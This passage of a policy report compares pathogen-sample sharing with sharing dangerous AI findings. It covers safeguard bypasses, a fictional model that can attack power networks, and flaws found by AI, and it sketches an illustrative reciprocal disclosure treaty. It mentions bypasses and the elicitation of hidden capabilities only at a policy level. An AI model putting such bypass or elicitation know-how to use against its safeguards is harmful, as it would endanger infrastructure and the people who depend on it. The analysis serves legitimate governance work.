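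Sharing knowledge can work where paying the laggard would not. If the leader only pays money, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the money and race while it still can. Continued sharing keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks the agreement. Stafford and Trager also found cases in which the agreement holds even though one player cannot see whether the other is cheating.

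Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager argue that this promise was essential to winning those countries' support. Others doubt that the United States saw the treaty as such a trade, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. The example supports the idea that rivals and weaker states can make such a bargain, but it also shows that the knowledge they exchange may be dangerous.

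That danger is the main reason the model fits AI findings poorly. The model assumes that shared knowledge creates no new risk of failure for the recipient, because the leader has already tested it. This may be true of a safer training method, but a safeguard bypass or a list of software faults can do harm as soon as someone misuses it. The model also separates the knowledge that the laggard receives from the breakthrough it gives up. Heron's elicitation method can't be divided this way, because it serves both defenders and attackers.

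The players in the model also agree on what a unit of knowledge is worth, but a government cannot properly judge a finding's worth until it has seen it. The model has only two players, but in practice a developer elsewhere could still make the breakthrough if China stopped its most advanced research, and American findings could leak to people who had made no promises. China has also given no sign that it would stop, and the September agreement does not call for a halt.

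Despite these objections, Stafford and Trager's model shows that a lagging country can bargain because it could do the dangerous research itself. China has that kind of leverage over the United States, but Kenya and Indonesia do not. In the simpler example based on Indonesia's bird flu samples, the source country's leverage came from other countries' need for its newest viruses.

### Software flaws that a state would rather keep

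Even if rivals trusted each other with a warning, they might not want to fix every software flaw. If American and Chinese electricity companies both use the control software in which Heron found 11 flaws, fixing them protects both countries. But if the US government keeps the flaws secret, it might be able to use them to break into Chinese networks, at the risk that China will find them and break into American ones.

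An invented example shows how the choice depends on that risk. Suppose a secret flaw is worth 30 units a year to a country's spies, while an attack through it would do the country 100 units of harm. If the chance that a rival finds and uses the flaw within the year is *r*, keeping it is worth 30 − 100*r*. The government gains by keeping the flaw if *r* is below 30 per cent, and by having it repaired if *r* is higher.

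Estimates made before the current generation of AI were mostly below that level. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 exploits, estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used different data and put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. Neither estimate measures how often the second discoverer was a hostile state.

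AI could considerably raise the chance that both countries find the same flaw, because countries with similar models can search the same code, and their findings are likely to overlap heavily. That would make secrecy less attractive to both. But a country with a much better model, which has the most flaws to share, also has the most reason to keep them secret, because it may expect its rival to miss them.

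Keeping a flaw secret can also harm countries that had no part in the decision. The US National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, according to *The Washington Post*. After someone stole the agency's attack tool, Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread to computers in about 150 countries, including those of British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

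The United States and China have both written rules on undisclosed flaws, but they regulate different things:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process, published in 2017 | Regulations on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021 |
| Whom it binds | Federal agencies that discover or acquire flaws | Makers of network products, network operators, and people who find or publish flaws |
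| Main duty | Submit new flaws to a review by several agencies | Makers must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days |
| Keeping a flaw secret | Allowed after review, with a new review each year | No published procedure for deciding what the state may keep |
| Telling foreigners | Agencies may tell allied governments in secret | Nobody may give undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker |

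The American policy favours disclosure unless there is a strong reason for secrecy, and reviewers must consider the effect on companies and international relations as well as on spying. But the NSA runs the review's secretariat, and some flaws are exempt, including those covered by agreements with foreign partners. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023 but did not publish how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell what share of flaws it discloses.

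China's rules let its government learn early of flaws that companies might otherwise fix before telling any authority. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study, traced how the industry ministry's reports can reach bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft has suggested that the rules contributed to Chinese state hackers using more unknown flaws. Its evidence is circumstantial, because an increase in attacks after the rules took effect does not show where the attackers got the flaws.

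In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, software used around the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, and the rules permit researchers to inform a foreign maker. But Chinese media reported that China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

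These rules would complicate the exchange of AI findings in both directions. A Chinese laboratory whose model found the 11 faults could tell the software's foreign maker but could not lawfully send the details to CAISI. If an American developer found a fault in a Chinese company's product and reported it privately, the company would have two days to inform its government. The Chinese state could then know about the fault for weeks before customers received a fix, even though the American developer had done what coordinated disclosure requires.

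## What the virus and AI cases have in common and where they differ

In all nine cases, one party held something that others wanted for their own protection. The cases differ in what the holder wanted in return, what it stood to lose by sharing, and whether the others could pressure it.

| Case | Who held what | Who wanted it | What was asked in return | What made sharing risky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
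| Indonesia's bird flu samples, 2006–07 | Indonesia held the newest H5N1 viruses | WHO laboratories and vaccine makers | Guaranteed access to vaccines | Indonesia would lose its bargaining power | Indonesia sent few samples, and governments began negotiating new rules |
| PIP Framework, 2011 | Countries with pandemic flu viruses | The WHO influenza network and vaccine makers | Vaccines, medicines or technology, and yearly payments | Companies might not deliver in a pandemic | Companies promised about 11 per cent of future vaccine production |
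| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Two research teams held the mutations | Flu laboratories and health officials | Secrecy, under the failed plan to redact | Someone could recreate the viruses | The journals published both papers in full |
| Omicron, 2021 | South Africa and Botswana held the first evidence | Every government | Nothing in advance, then an end to travel bans | Other countries would close their borders | South Africa reported at once and lost trade and tourism |
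| PABS annex, 2025–26 | Countries that discover dangerous pathogens | Laboratories and manufacturers | A fifth of the vaccines, medicines and tests in a pandemic | Anonymous users could take sequences and owe nothing | Governments have not finished the annex |
| AI institutes and developers, 2024–26 | A few institutes and six developers held test results and bypasses | Other institutes and governments | Similar information, or limits on its use | Leaks and lost commercial advantage | Testing methods spread widely, sensitive findings much less |
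| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic held the model and the flaws it found | Software makers, banks and governments | Defensive use | Attackers could get the model | Repairs were available to everyone, but early access went mostly to Americans |
| US order, June 2026 | Anthropic held the models, and the US government controlled access | Allied governments and customers | A repair of the bypass, which only Anthropic could make | Hostile users could exploit the bypass | Allies lost access, and some waited months for Mythos 5 |
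| United States and China, 2026 | Each held its own findings | The other government | Matching promises | Helping a rival or exposing secrets | They agreed on an incident channel but not on sharing findings |

The PIP Framework and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement set terms before anyone knew what they would be sharing. The officials and scientists who handled the bird flu papers had to invent rules for a finding that already existed, and they ran out of time. Early rules are not enough, though. South Africa was entitled to some protection from excessive travel bans under the International Health Regulations, but nobody could enforce it.

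The holders also had different reasons for caution. Indonesia and South Africa mainly risked harming their own interests by sharing. *Data, disease and diplomacy*, a study of the GISAID database, adds that governments do not want to be seen as the country that "caused" a pandemic. With the bird flu papers and the AI findings, the greater danger was that a recipient would use the material to hurt people. An AI developer therefore has a better reason for secrecy than Indonesia had.

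### The reversal of leverage

In the virus disputes, poorer countries often had the virus samples and richer countries had the remedies, so each side needed something from the other and could bargain. *Pathogen sharing in the digital age* (Jon, 2025) describes this pattern during COVID-19, when scientists often detected pathogens in the Global South while the Global North hoarded vaccines. In AI, the United States and China have the leading developers, most of the findings, and the models best at detecting software flaws. Other countries have little of comparable value to withhold.

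The United States has both demanded access and denied it. Fidler records that in 2007, when Indonesia had the viruses, the US delegation told the World Health Assembly that all nations must share samples "without preconditions". In June 2026, when American companies had the models, the US government cut off its allies' access without consulting them. The two positions are legally consistent, because the delegation relied on a health treaty and no equivalent treaty covers AI. But the delegation also argued that withholding samples puts everyone at risk, and that argument applies equally to withholding a warning that the fictional model Heron can take over power networks.

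The reversal is only partial. Laboratories in rich countries made the discoveries in the bird flu papers, although the original viruses came from Indonesia and Vietnam. AI developers also do not control every remedy. Volunteers in many countries maintain the open-source software in which Mythos found flaws, and Anthropic depends on them to release fixes. The volunteers could in theory demand something in return, but delaying a fix would endanger their own users.

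### What other countries can bargain with

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes new international institutions but leaves the Global South's bargaining power to further research. Countries without a leading developer have at least five possible sources of leverage: their markets, the chip supply chain, data about local incidents, sites for data centres, and votes in international bodies.

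**Markets** are the most promising, but few governments have used them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules and policies of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a leading developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated, although Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample.

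One country's rules may also do little for other countries. If a developer strengthens a model's safeguards to satisfy the EU, customers in Nairobi may well get the same improvement, but a report on the model's dangers goes only to the regulator that can demand it. Schwab and colleagues describe a related argument that developers can easily give Europe full documentation while disclosing the minimum elsewhere. To get the report, Kenya would need its own legal right to it or an agreement with the EU.

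**The chip supply chain** has provided less leverage in practice than it seems to offer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former US and Dutch officials about their governments' talks, from 2022 to 2024, on restricting sales of an older type of ASML machine to China. The United States could have imposed restrictions itself, under a rule covering foreign goods made with American technology. Former US officials said they had held back mainly to protect their alliances, and none of them mentioned fearing Dutch retaliation.

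Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI institute, argues that a supplier has real leverage only if the stronger country has no easy substitute, that country would lose more than the supplier from a cut-off, and the supplier could withstand retaliation. The Netherlands meets the first condition but would struggle to meet the other two, because ASML depends on American components, including a light source made in San Diego. The Dutch did not threaten a cut-off in those talks and were not asking for AI models, so the case does not show how the United States would respond to such a threat.

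Nobody seems to have tried it since. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (December 2026), Boekestijn proposed that Europe deny ASML machines to the United States unless Europe got access to advanced American models. European governments had done almost the opposite in June, when the EU and several of its neighbours or members joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on AI supply chains, while the US government was restricting their access to those models (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). They may have received private assurances in return, but neither side has announced any.

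**Local incident data** is the closest AI equivalent to Indonesia's virus samples, because it comes from a country's own territory. A government that recorded the first AI-run attack on a power network would have evidence that developers and other governments badly wanted. No country in these cases withheld such data to get findings in return. Kenya contributed language expertise and fraud tests to the evaluator network without obtaining a right to anyone's findings. Any leverage from withholding incident data might also be brief, because attackers would probably use the same method elsewhere. Brazil lost its leverage over Zika samples once the virus reached Puerto Rico.

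Hosting **data centres** can give a country access to AI products. The analyst Anton Leicht favours deals that give countries access to American models in return for computing facilities, according to Reed's summary of an interview. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) cautions that hosting AI infrastructure does little for a country's cyber defence and does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It cites OpenAI's partnership programme, which has offered nationwide chatbot access in the United Arab Emirates. Such access is useful but does not include advance notice of a dangerous capability. An Emirati minister was still asking Washington in July to include trusted partners in decisions about AI controls, as Axios reported.

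Votes are the only leverage that poorer countries have openly used. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to Newsday. The panel will assess existing research (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*), so it may not see what developers keep private. In November, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, for a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. This time the EU also objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

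Votes had more effect in the virus dispute because the WHO already coordinated the laboratories that shared flu viruses, so the World Health Assembly could ask it to rewrite the terms they worked under. The UN runs no comparable network for AI findings, and its resolutions cannot oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to join one.

Of the five, only market access has plausibly helped a government get closer to a dangerous model, and the evidence from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is weak. The EU is also an unusually large market, so smaller countries would probably have to set common reporting rules to get the same attention from developers.

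### How a finding differs from a virus sample

The WHO can record where a virus sample goes because someone has to ship it. A written AI finding can reach thousands of people in seconds, as a genetic sequence can, and the sender can't reliably count the copies. Easy copying makes it dangerous to share a safeguard bypass or an elicitation method, but it also helps distribute warnings and software fixes, which should reach as many people as possible.

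Access to a model is more like a sample in this respect, because the developer can monitor it and cut it off. That should make a developer more willing to grant access, but it leaves the recipient dependent on others' permission. Axios reported that the US government kept the power to withdraw foreign access again after lifting its June order.

Findings also go out of date at different speeds. What the 2012 papers found about which mutations helped those viruses spread between ferrets will stay true. A software fault matters much less once everyone has installed the fix, and a bypass may stop working after the developer retrains the model. Access can go out of date just as fast. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that a newer version already existed by the time ENISA got Mythos 5.

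This short life makes it easier to share details safely, because the holder can often wait for a repair and then publish. The bird flu papers had no comparable date after which they would be safe to publish. But an AI finding that reaches a country only after months of negotiation may be of little use. The general warning and, sometimes, the elicitation method stay useful for longer. If Heron can take over a power network, later models probably can too, and the tools that brought out this ability may work on them. A government can therefore still act on a late warning, and a developer may need to protect the method long after engineers have repaired the 11 faults.

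The hardest difference to overcome is ownership. The Convention on Biological Diversity gives governments a legal basis for controlling access to viruses found in their territory. An AI finding usually belongs to the company that made it, so Kenya cannot claim sovereignty over a test run in California. Private ownership does have one advantage, because a handful of developers hold most of the findings and each can sign a contract, whereas a new virus might appear in any of nearly 200 countries.

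Even a developer that is willing to share its findings may need its government's permission. US export rules cover some technical information about producing dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a company might need a licence to give foreign colleagues test results containing such information. The Dutch government similarly required Ron Fouchier to get an export licence in 2012. A contract between a developer and a foreign institute could therefore fail for reasons outside their control.

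### A warning, a remedy and a share of the wider gains

Countries that complain of unequal access are often asking for several different things:

- **A warning** is notice of a danger, with enough detail to prepare for it.
- **A remedy** reduces the danger. Examples are a vaccine, a software repair and access to a model for defence.
- **A share of the wider gains** is part of the profit, technology or influence that others get from the material.

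In the Heron case, Kenya might want to know eight weeks before release that the model can attack power networks. It might also want fixes for the control software its power companies use. If Kenya asked for cheap use of Heron in its industry, or for a say in how Heron's developer is regulated, it would be claiming a share of the wider gains.

The virus history most strongly supports the demand for a warning. Fidler notes that in May 2006, before Indonesia stopped sharing, the World Health Assembly urged countries to promptly send "information and relevant biological materials" on dangerous flu strains. The revised health regulations then made reporting a legal duty, and even Indonesia was willing to allow diagnostic use of its viruses. Governments have broadly accepted that countries should warn one another of dangers, though they have disagreed about whether a warning must include a sample.

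International health rules have done a poor job of protecting the country that gives the warning. South Africa, for example, faced travel bans after it reported Omicron. A duty to warn, whether it falls on governments or developers, is likely to work badly if those who report first suffer for it.

The demand for a remedy also has good support. Within a year of COVID-19 vaccines becoming available, rich countries had vaccinated 70 per cent of their people, compared with 4 per cent in low-income countries. *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026) cites modelling in which sharing the vaccines equally would have reduced infections in the first six months by about 26 per cent in low-income countries and 15 per cent in high-income ones. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos all work for the WHO, which runs the PIP Framework they recommend, and the figures depend on a model.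 Still, the figures suggest that rich countries can benefit from giving up some of their supply.

The case is even stronger for a software repair, because Kenya can install it without taking it from anyone else. It is weaker for access to a model like Mythos, because every new user adds some risk of misuse or theft. The history of virus sharing therefore supports a general right to repairs better than it supports a general right to the tools that find flaws.

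Rawlings and colleagues warn that the PIP contracts are subject to national export rules, so a government could stop a manufacturer from sending the WHO the vaccine it promised. The US order had much the same effect on foreign partners who were due to receive Mythos 5. A company's promise is much less reliable if its government has not agreed to honour it.

Countries with no findings to share face a further problem. The PIP Framework distributes vaccine by need, but manufacturers accepted those terms because they wanted the viruses they got in exchange. The framework shows that sharing remedies by need is workable, but it gives little reason to expect AI companies to agree when they need nothing in return.

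The virus cases provide the least support for a share of the wider gains. Access and benefit-sharing assumes that a provider contributed something to the product, and even then the return has been uncertain. Guinea got no share of the Ebola drug that Regeneron developed from a Guinean patient's virus sequence. Shao (2026), in *Beyond frictionless access*, argues that crediting each product to one country or sequence would be scientifically artificial, because many samples and technologies usually contribute. Shao suggests pooling the money instead. In an illustrative formula for dividing it, a country's contributions count for only 20 per cent of its score, current health needs count for 40 per cent, and vulnerability and gaps in capacity make up the rest.

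Most countries contributed even less to a finding like Heron's than Guinea did to that drug. Kenya would have a fair claim to use a test that its own staff helped write, but that work would not entitle it to a share of Heron's profits. A claim based on everyone's writing having helped train the model would apply to AI in general, whether or not the model was dangerous. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for including countries that have little part in AI development. It recommends better internet connections, national data infrastructure, education and stronger regional bodies. These may be good policies, but the case for them rests on fairness and development, and they would not help a power company identify which fault to repair.

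Countries that supply viruses have had good reason to press all three demands together, because they lose their leverage once they hand over the samples. *Africa's Critical Role in Shaping and Implementing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS Annex* argues that African countries must write their leverage into the annex's legal text, because their scientific contributions and leadership will not be enough.

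Countries that lack AI findings are in a different position because they have no warning of their own to withhold. They would lose little by asking for warnings and repairs now and negotiating the wider gains separately. Developers and their governments could also agree to send a short notice about power networks much more easily than they could agree to transfer technology. If excluded countries insisted on settling everything at once, they might wait years for warnings they could have had sooner.

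## What a reciprocal agreement on AI findings could contain

Existing proposals cover parts of a reciprocal agreement on AI findings, including who would collect reports, how outsiders could test a model and what richer countries might offer. Most apply only within one country or a group of allies.

### Early-warning proposals

The most detailed scheme is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal for a US reporting system. Developers, outside evaluators and others who find dangerous capabilities would report them to a US government coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and send the serious ones to defenders, such as the agency that protects power networks. By the proposal's estimate, the coordinator's office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Congress would have to create the office and protect those who report.

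The proposal illustrates its intended result with a hypothetical case. Partway through training, a developer discovers that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The government checks the finding, and federal agencies work with the developer to find and repair flaws. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks on the United States achieve little. Experience with Claude Mythos suggests this outcome is optimistic, because maintainers had patched only a small share of the reported flaws by November 2026.

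The scheme is American, but it lists warning other affected governments as one possible response. Officials could send these warnings through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), agreements with individual countries or wider non-proliferation groups. According to the proposal, early warning gives defenders extra time only while attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Warning 100 governments makes it more likely that attackers will find out, so it is safest to do so while the developer still controls the model.

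Other proposals include more countries but give less detail. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, recommended testing before deployment and incident reports within 72 hours (*Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report, Calls For Global Rules*, Free Press Journal, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to trusted evaluation in every region. They also asked UN members to consider a body that would bring governments together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Such a body could respond to a finding before anyone was hurt. But the United States, China and Britain, whose governments are likely to hold the most findings, did not sign the call.

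Britain and Canada made a narrower agreement in October. They promised regular exchanges on advanced AI capabilities and said they would use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The announcement sets no deadlines and does not define what either country must report.

### Allied forums and benefit-sharing

The US order of June 2026 prompted several proposals for deciding which foreigners should have access to American models. Within days, G7 leaders discussed exempting a few "trusted partners", according to diplomatic sources in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A US executive order on AI, EO 14409, uses the same phrase for organisations that may get models early. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026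 AI Safety Fellows* describes a project that would have the government publish its criteria for choosing these partners. Aspen Digital also wants public eligibility rules, and argues that publishing them need not reveal sensitive technical details. An excluded government would then at least know what it had to change.

GMF proposed a permanent transatlantic working group on frontier AI, where governments could settle disputes over export controls before they cut off anyone's access. It would build on a planned US–EU agreement to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules. GMF rejects existing export-control groups as too slow because they have many members and decide by consensus. A small forum could act faster, but it would leave out China and almost every poorer country.

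Benefit-sharing proposals would include more of those countries. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to advanced models, and money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes how access could depend on whether a country adopts common safety standards. An earlier paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread useful technology to countries that AI developers neglect. More speculatively, the Collaborative could also give governments a legitimate way to use powerful models.

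*Sharing the AI Windfall* treats these benefits as something the United States could trade. For example, it could give allies monitored access to unreleased models in return for action to stop weaponised AI from spreading. The article distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power mostly unchanged, from power-sharing, which significantly strengthens the recipient. In the Heron example, providing a software patch would be benefit-sharing, while providing a copy of Heron without safeguards would be power-sharing.

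Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that sharing AI benefits on American terms could concentrate power further in the United States and China. This is a serious objection to offering access that Washington can withdraw. It applies less to patches, which keep working even if Washington later stops sharing.

### Sharing a result without the method or the model

A government may want proof of what Heron can do when the developer will not hand over the model and the evaluators will not reveal their test. Four methods offer different degrees of secrecy:

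| Method | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure site | Evaluators use isolated computers in a guarded building and leave with an agreed report | Travel, security checks and staff to supervise visits | Visitors remember what they learn |
| Remote testing with limited access | Evaluators use a temporary account while the model stays on the developer's servers | Staff to set up and monitor accounts | The developer can see the test, and an evaluator can misuse the model |
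| Secure enclave | A protected part of a computer runs the test and releases only the score | Special hardware and careful preparation | Both sides must trust the hardware, and neither sees why the model failed |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer proves mathematically that its model got a certain score | Far more computing than the test itself | The developer normally has to see the test |

The first two are forms of structured access, in which a developer lets outsiders examine a model under controlled conditions. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to what each evaluator needs. These controls reduce the risk of theft but not of misuse. To measure a model's full abilities, evaluators often need a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and a dishonest evaluator could use that version to plan an attack. Evaluators who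 work with several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

A secure enclave can run a test on a model without revealing the test to the developer or the model's weights to the tester. Suppose the British institute wants to run a secret power-network test on Heron. The institute and the developer first inspect a short program that will run the test and release only the number of successes. The institute then sends the enclave its encrypted test, and the developer sends Heron's encrypted weights. The enclave runs the program and produces a signed record of the program it ran and the result, such as 14 successes in 20 attempts.

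The method has practical problems. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Attackers have also extracted secrets from some enclaves by exploiting hardware flaws. Elicitation is a greater problem for dangerous-capability tests. Heron failed every attempt until evaluators gave it better tools, and they could hardly have chosen those tools without seeing how it failed. If the enclave reveals only a score of zero, the institute may wrongly conclude that Heron is harmless.

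With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a hash of Heron's weights, which fixes the model it will test. It then runs the test and computes a proof that this model got the score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. To hide the test from the developer too, the two sides would need to add another technique, such as an enclave. Heron's attack on a network might involve thousands of steps, so a proof would take a lot of computation. Charnock and colleagues think private methods must become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

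For now, secure sites and remote accounts are better for discovering what a model can do. An enclave is more useful for confirming a known result, especially between rivals. A government cannot use any of the four to determine whether the test was a good one.

### An illustrative draft

The draft below is illustrative, and its thresholds, deadlines and sums are invented. Governments would sign the agreement, and developers would sign standard contracts with a small coordinating office. Each government would also authorize its developers in advance to send the required reports abroad, so that export law could not delay a warning.

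Clause 1 would require a developer or national AI institute to give notice when a model without safeguards completes a task on an agreed list in at least one attempt in ten, if no model on sale can do the same. One such task is taking control of a realistic copy of a power network. The clause would also require notice of any safeguard bypass that lets customers do anything on the list.

A numerical danger threshold is useful because, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out, "high" danger might mean ten expected deaths to one official and a thousand to another. But a developer could avoid reaching the threshold by testing badly, so the agreement would have to require developers to run every listed test before releasing a model and to meet a minimum standard for eliciting its capabilities.

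**Clause 2: Who receives what, and when.** The deadlines run from the moment the finder confirms the result.

| Material | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result, score and suggested precautions | Coordinating office | 24 hours |
| Details of software flaws | Makers of the software | 24 hours |
| Safeguard bypass | Developers whose models may have the same weakness | 24 hours |
| Warning without the model's name or the method | Every member government | 72 hours |
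| Model's name and score | Institutes that have passed a security inspection | 7 days |
| Tasks and elicitation method | The same institutes, at a secure site | 14 days |
| Model weights | Nobody | None |

US law offers a precedent for the short deadlines. According to the 2024 proposal, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, and federal agencies must do so within one hour. The draft allows more time than the one-hour rule because a finding is not yet an attack. The office should write every warning as if it will leak, since it cannot expect every government to keep a secret.

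**Clause 3: Limits on use.** Recipients may use the material to warn, repair and test. They may not use it for attacks or spying, or to make a model more capable. The finder's own government must let software makers repair every flaw, so the United States could not keep any of Heron's 11 flaws for its spies. The office would be unlikely to catch an intelligence agency breaking these limits, so it would send the details of flaws to software makers and not to other governments.

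Clause 4 sets out what recipients owe. Each government keeps an official on call day and night and passes warnings to the companies at risk. Within 30 days, it tells the office which precautions those companies took. It also reports AI-run attacks on its own networks and shares any findings of its own. These reports let a country with no AI institute contribute evidence that others need.

**Clause 5 sets out what recipients are owed.** Every member gets patches free on the day of release. Members with few experts can ask for a visiting team to test important systems. Operators of essential services can also get 90 days of monitored access to an AI tool for finding flaws in their own software. An operator qualifies if it serves at least a tenth of its country's people, so that small countries are not at a disadvantage. Developers pay for this help through an annual fee based on their sales,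 much as flu vaccine makers fund the PIP Framework.

**Clause 6: Protection for the reporter.** A government may not fine a developer or suspend its model because of a report until the developer has had 14 days to fix the problem. The office can waive this delay if it finds an immediate danger. Reports are exempt from freedom-of-information laws, and employees may report a finding that their company conceals. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends similar protections because companies fear losing trade secrets and many employees have signed confidentiality agreements. A member may not restrict trade with a country merely because that country reported a danger.

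**Clause 7: Penalties.** Each developer leaves a deposit with the office and loses it for concealing a finding. Suppose reporting would cost a developer €30 million in delays and legal work, and the developer sees a 40 per cent chance of being caught if it conceals the finding. The deposit must then exceed €75 million for concealment to cost more on average than reporting. If clause 6 halves the cost of reporting, the deposit need only exceed €37.5 million. A government that breaks the rules loses access to scores, methods and tools. It keeps receiving warnings and patches so that its citizens are not left exposed because of its misconduct.

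### Heron under the draft

Suppose the US institute confirms Heron's result eight weeks before the planned release. Eight of the 11 faults are in American and European software, and the other three are in a Chinese company's product. Britain is a full member, while China has joined only for warnings and repairs. Suppose also that Malawi has no AI institute.

| Time | Event | Britain | China | Malawi |
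|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Evaluators confirm the result | Knows nothing yet | Knows nothing yet | Knows nothing yet |
| Hour 12 | The US institute reports to the office and tells the software makers about the faults | Government still knows nothing | The Chinese company learns of three faults | Knows nothing yet |
| Hour 36 | The office sends its warning | Alerts its power companies | Alerts its power companies | Its on-call official telephones the national power company |
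| Hour 60 | China's legal deadline for reporting the three faults expires | No change | The industry ministry has the details | The power company has closed unnecessary remote connections |
| Day 7 | The office releases Heron's name and score | Its institute receives both | Receives neither | Receives neither, but a visiting team arrives |
| Day 14 | The secure site opens | Its evaluators study the method and then test other models | No access | The power company gets a monitored tool |
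| Day 21 | Software makers release patches | Companies install them | Companies install them | The visiting team helps to install them |
| Day 56 | Heron goes on sale | Most systems are ready | Most systems are ready | The main systems are ready |

Malawi gets about 54 days' notice, when it might otherwise have heard nothing until Heron went on sale. Even without knowing how Heron works, the power company can use that time to close remote connections, change suppliers' passwords, store backups offline and practise running the network by hand. These steps would make many attacks harder and recovery faster, though they would not stop every attack.

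Britain gets the same early warning and later learns enough to test other models. It still depends on the American evaluators' judgement for the first week. If the evaluators had stopped after Heron's first 20 failures, nobody would have received anything.

The three faults in the Chinese company's product are the weakest point, because the industry ministry would know about them for more than two weeks before customers got a patch. The US institute could delay telling the company, but then the company's customers, perhaps including Malawi's power company, would stay exposed longer. Sending a suggested repair with each report would shorten the gap. The United States also has an advantage, because its evaluators know about all 11 faults from the start.

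The schedule would suit a biological finding much less well. War on the Rocks notes that government and industry have no established channels for sharing information about biological risks, whereas channels for cyber risks are more developed. There is also no equivalent of a software patch to protect a population. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a hypothetical tool that produces dangerous virus designs existing safety checks would miss. One response is for companies that make DNA to screen orders better, but many others could have a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. The office might therefore need to tell DNA companies and a few health agencies first, and send other governments only general advice until the new screening worked.

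### Enforcement, dangerous benefits and delay

An American president could ignore the draft and order developers to stop reporting abroad. Even close allies have reason to worry about this, because Britain's early access to new models has twice depended on a decision in Washington. In September 2026, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October, it had dropped its request that developers withhold the models, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

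No clause can remove that dependence, but the order in which members share things can limit the damage. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests small, reversible steps, penalties agreed in advance, and valuable assets held by a third party. It also concedes that a country with a large enough lead in AI might break almost any promise with little harm to itself. Recipients should therefore put most weight on benefits that nobody can take back, which is why the draft delivers them first. A later US order could close Britain's account, but a power company would keep the warnings it had received and the patches it had installed.

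The tools in clause 5 raise a different problem, because a model that finds flaws in Malawi's power software can find them in a neighbour's. Developers could offer an older model, limit its speed, filter its answers and watch how customers use it. They could also keep the model and examine the software themselves. Malawi would then get a list of faults without the tool, but foreigners would see the weaknesses in its power network, which many governments would refuse to allow.

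A developer that can cut off a thief's access to the tool could also cut off a hospital's in the middle of a repair. To prevent this, the draft could guarantee the 90 days of access unless the office had evidence that the user had misused the tool. The US government might not accept that limit, and without its consent the promised access would be unreliable.

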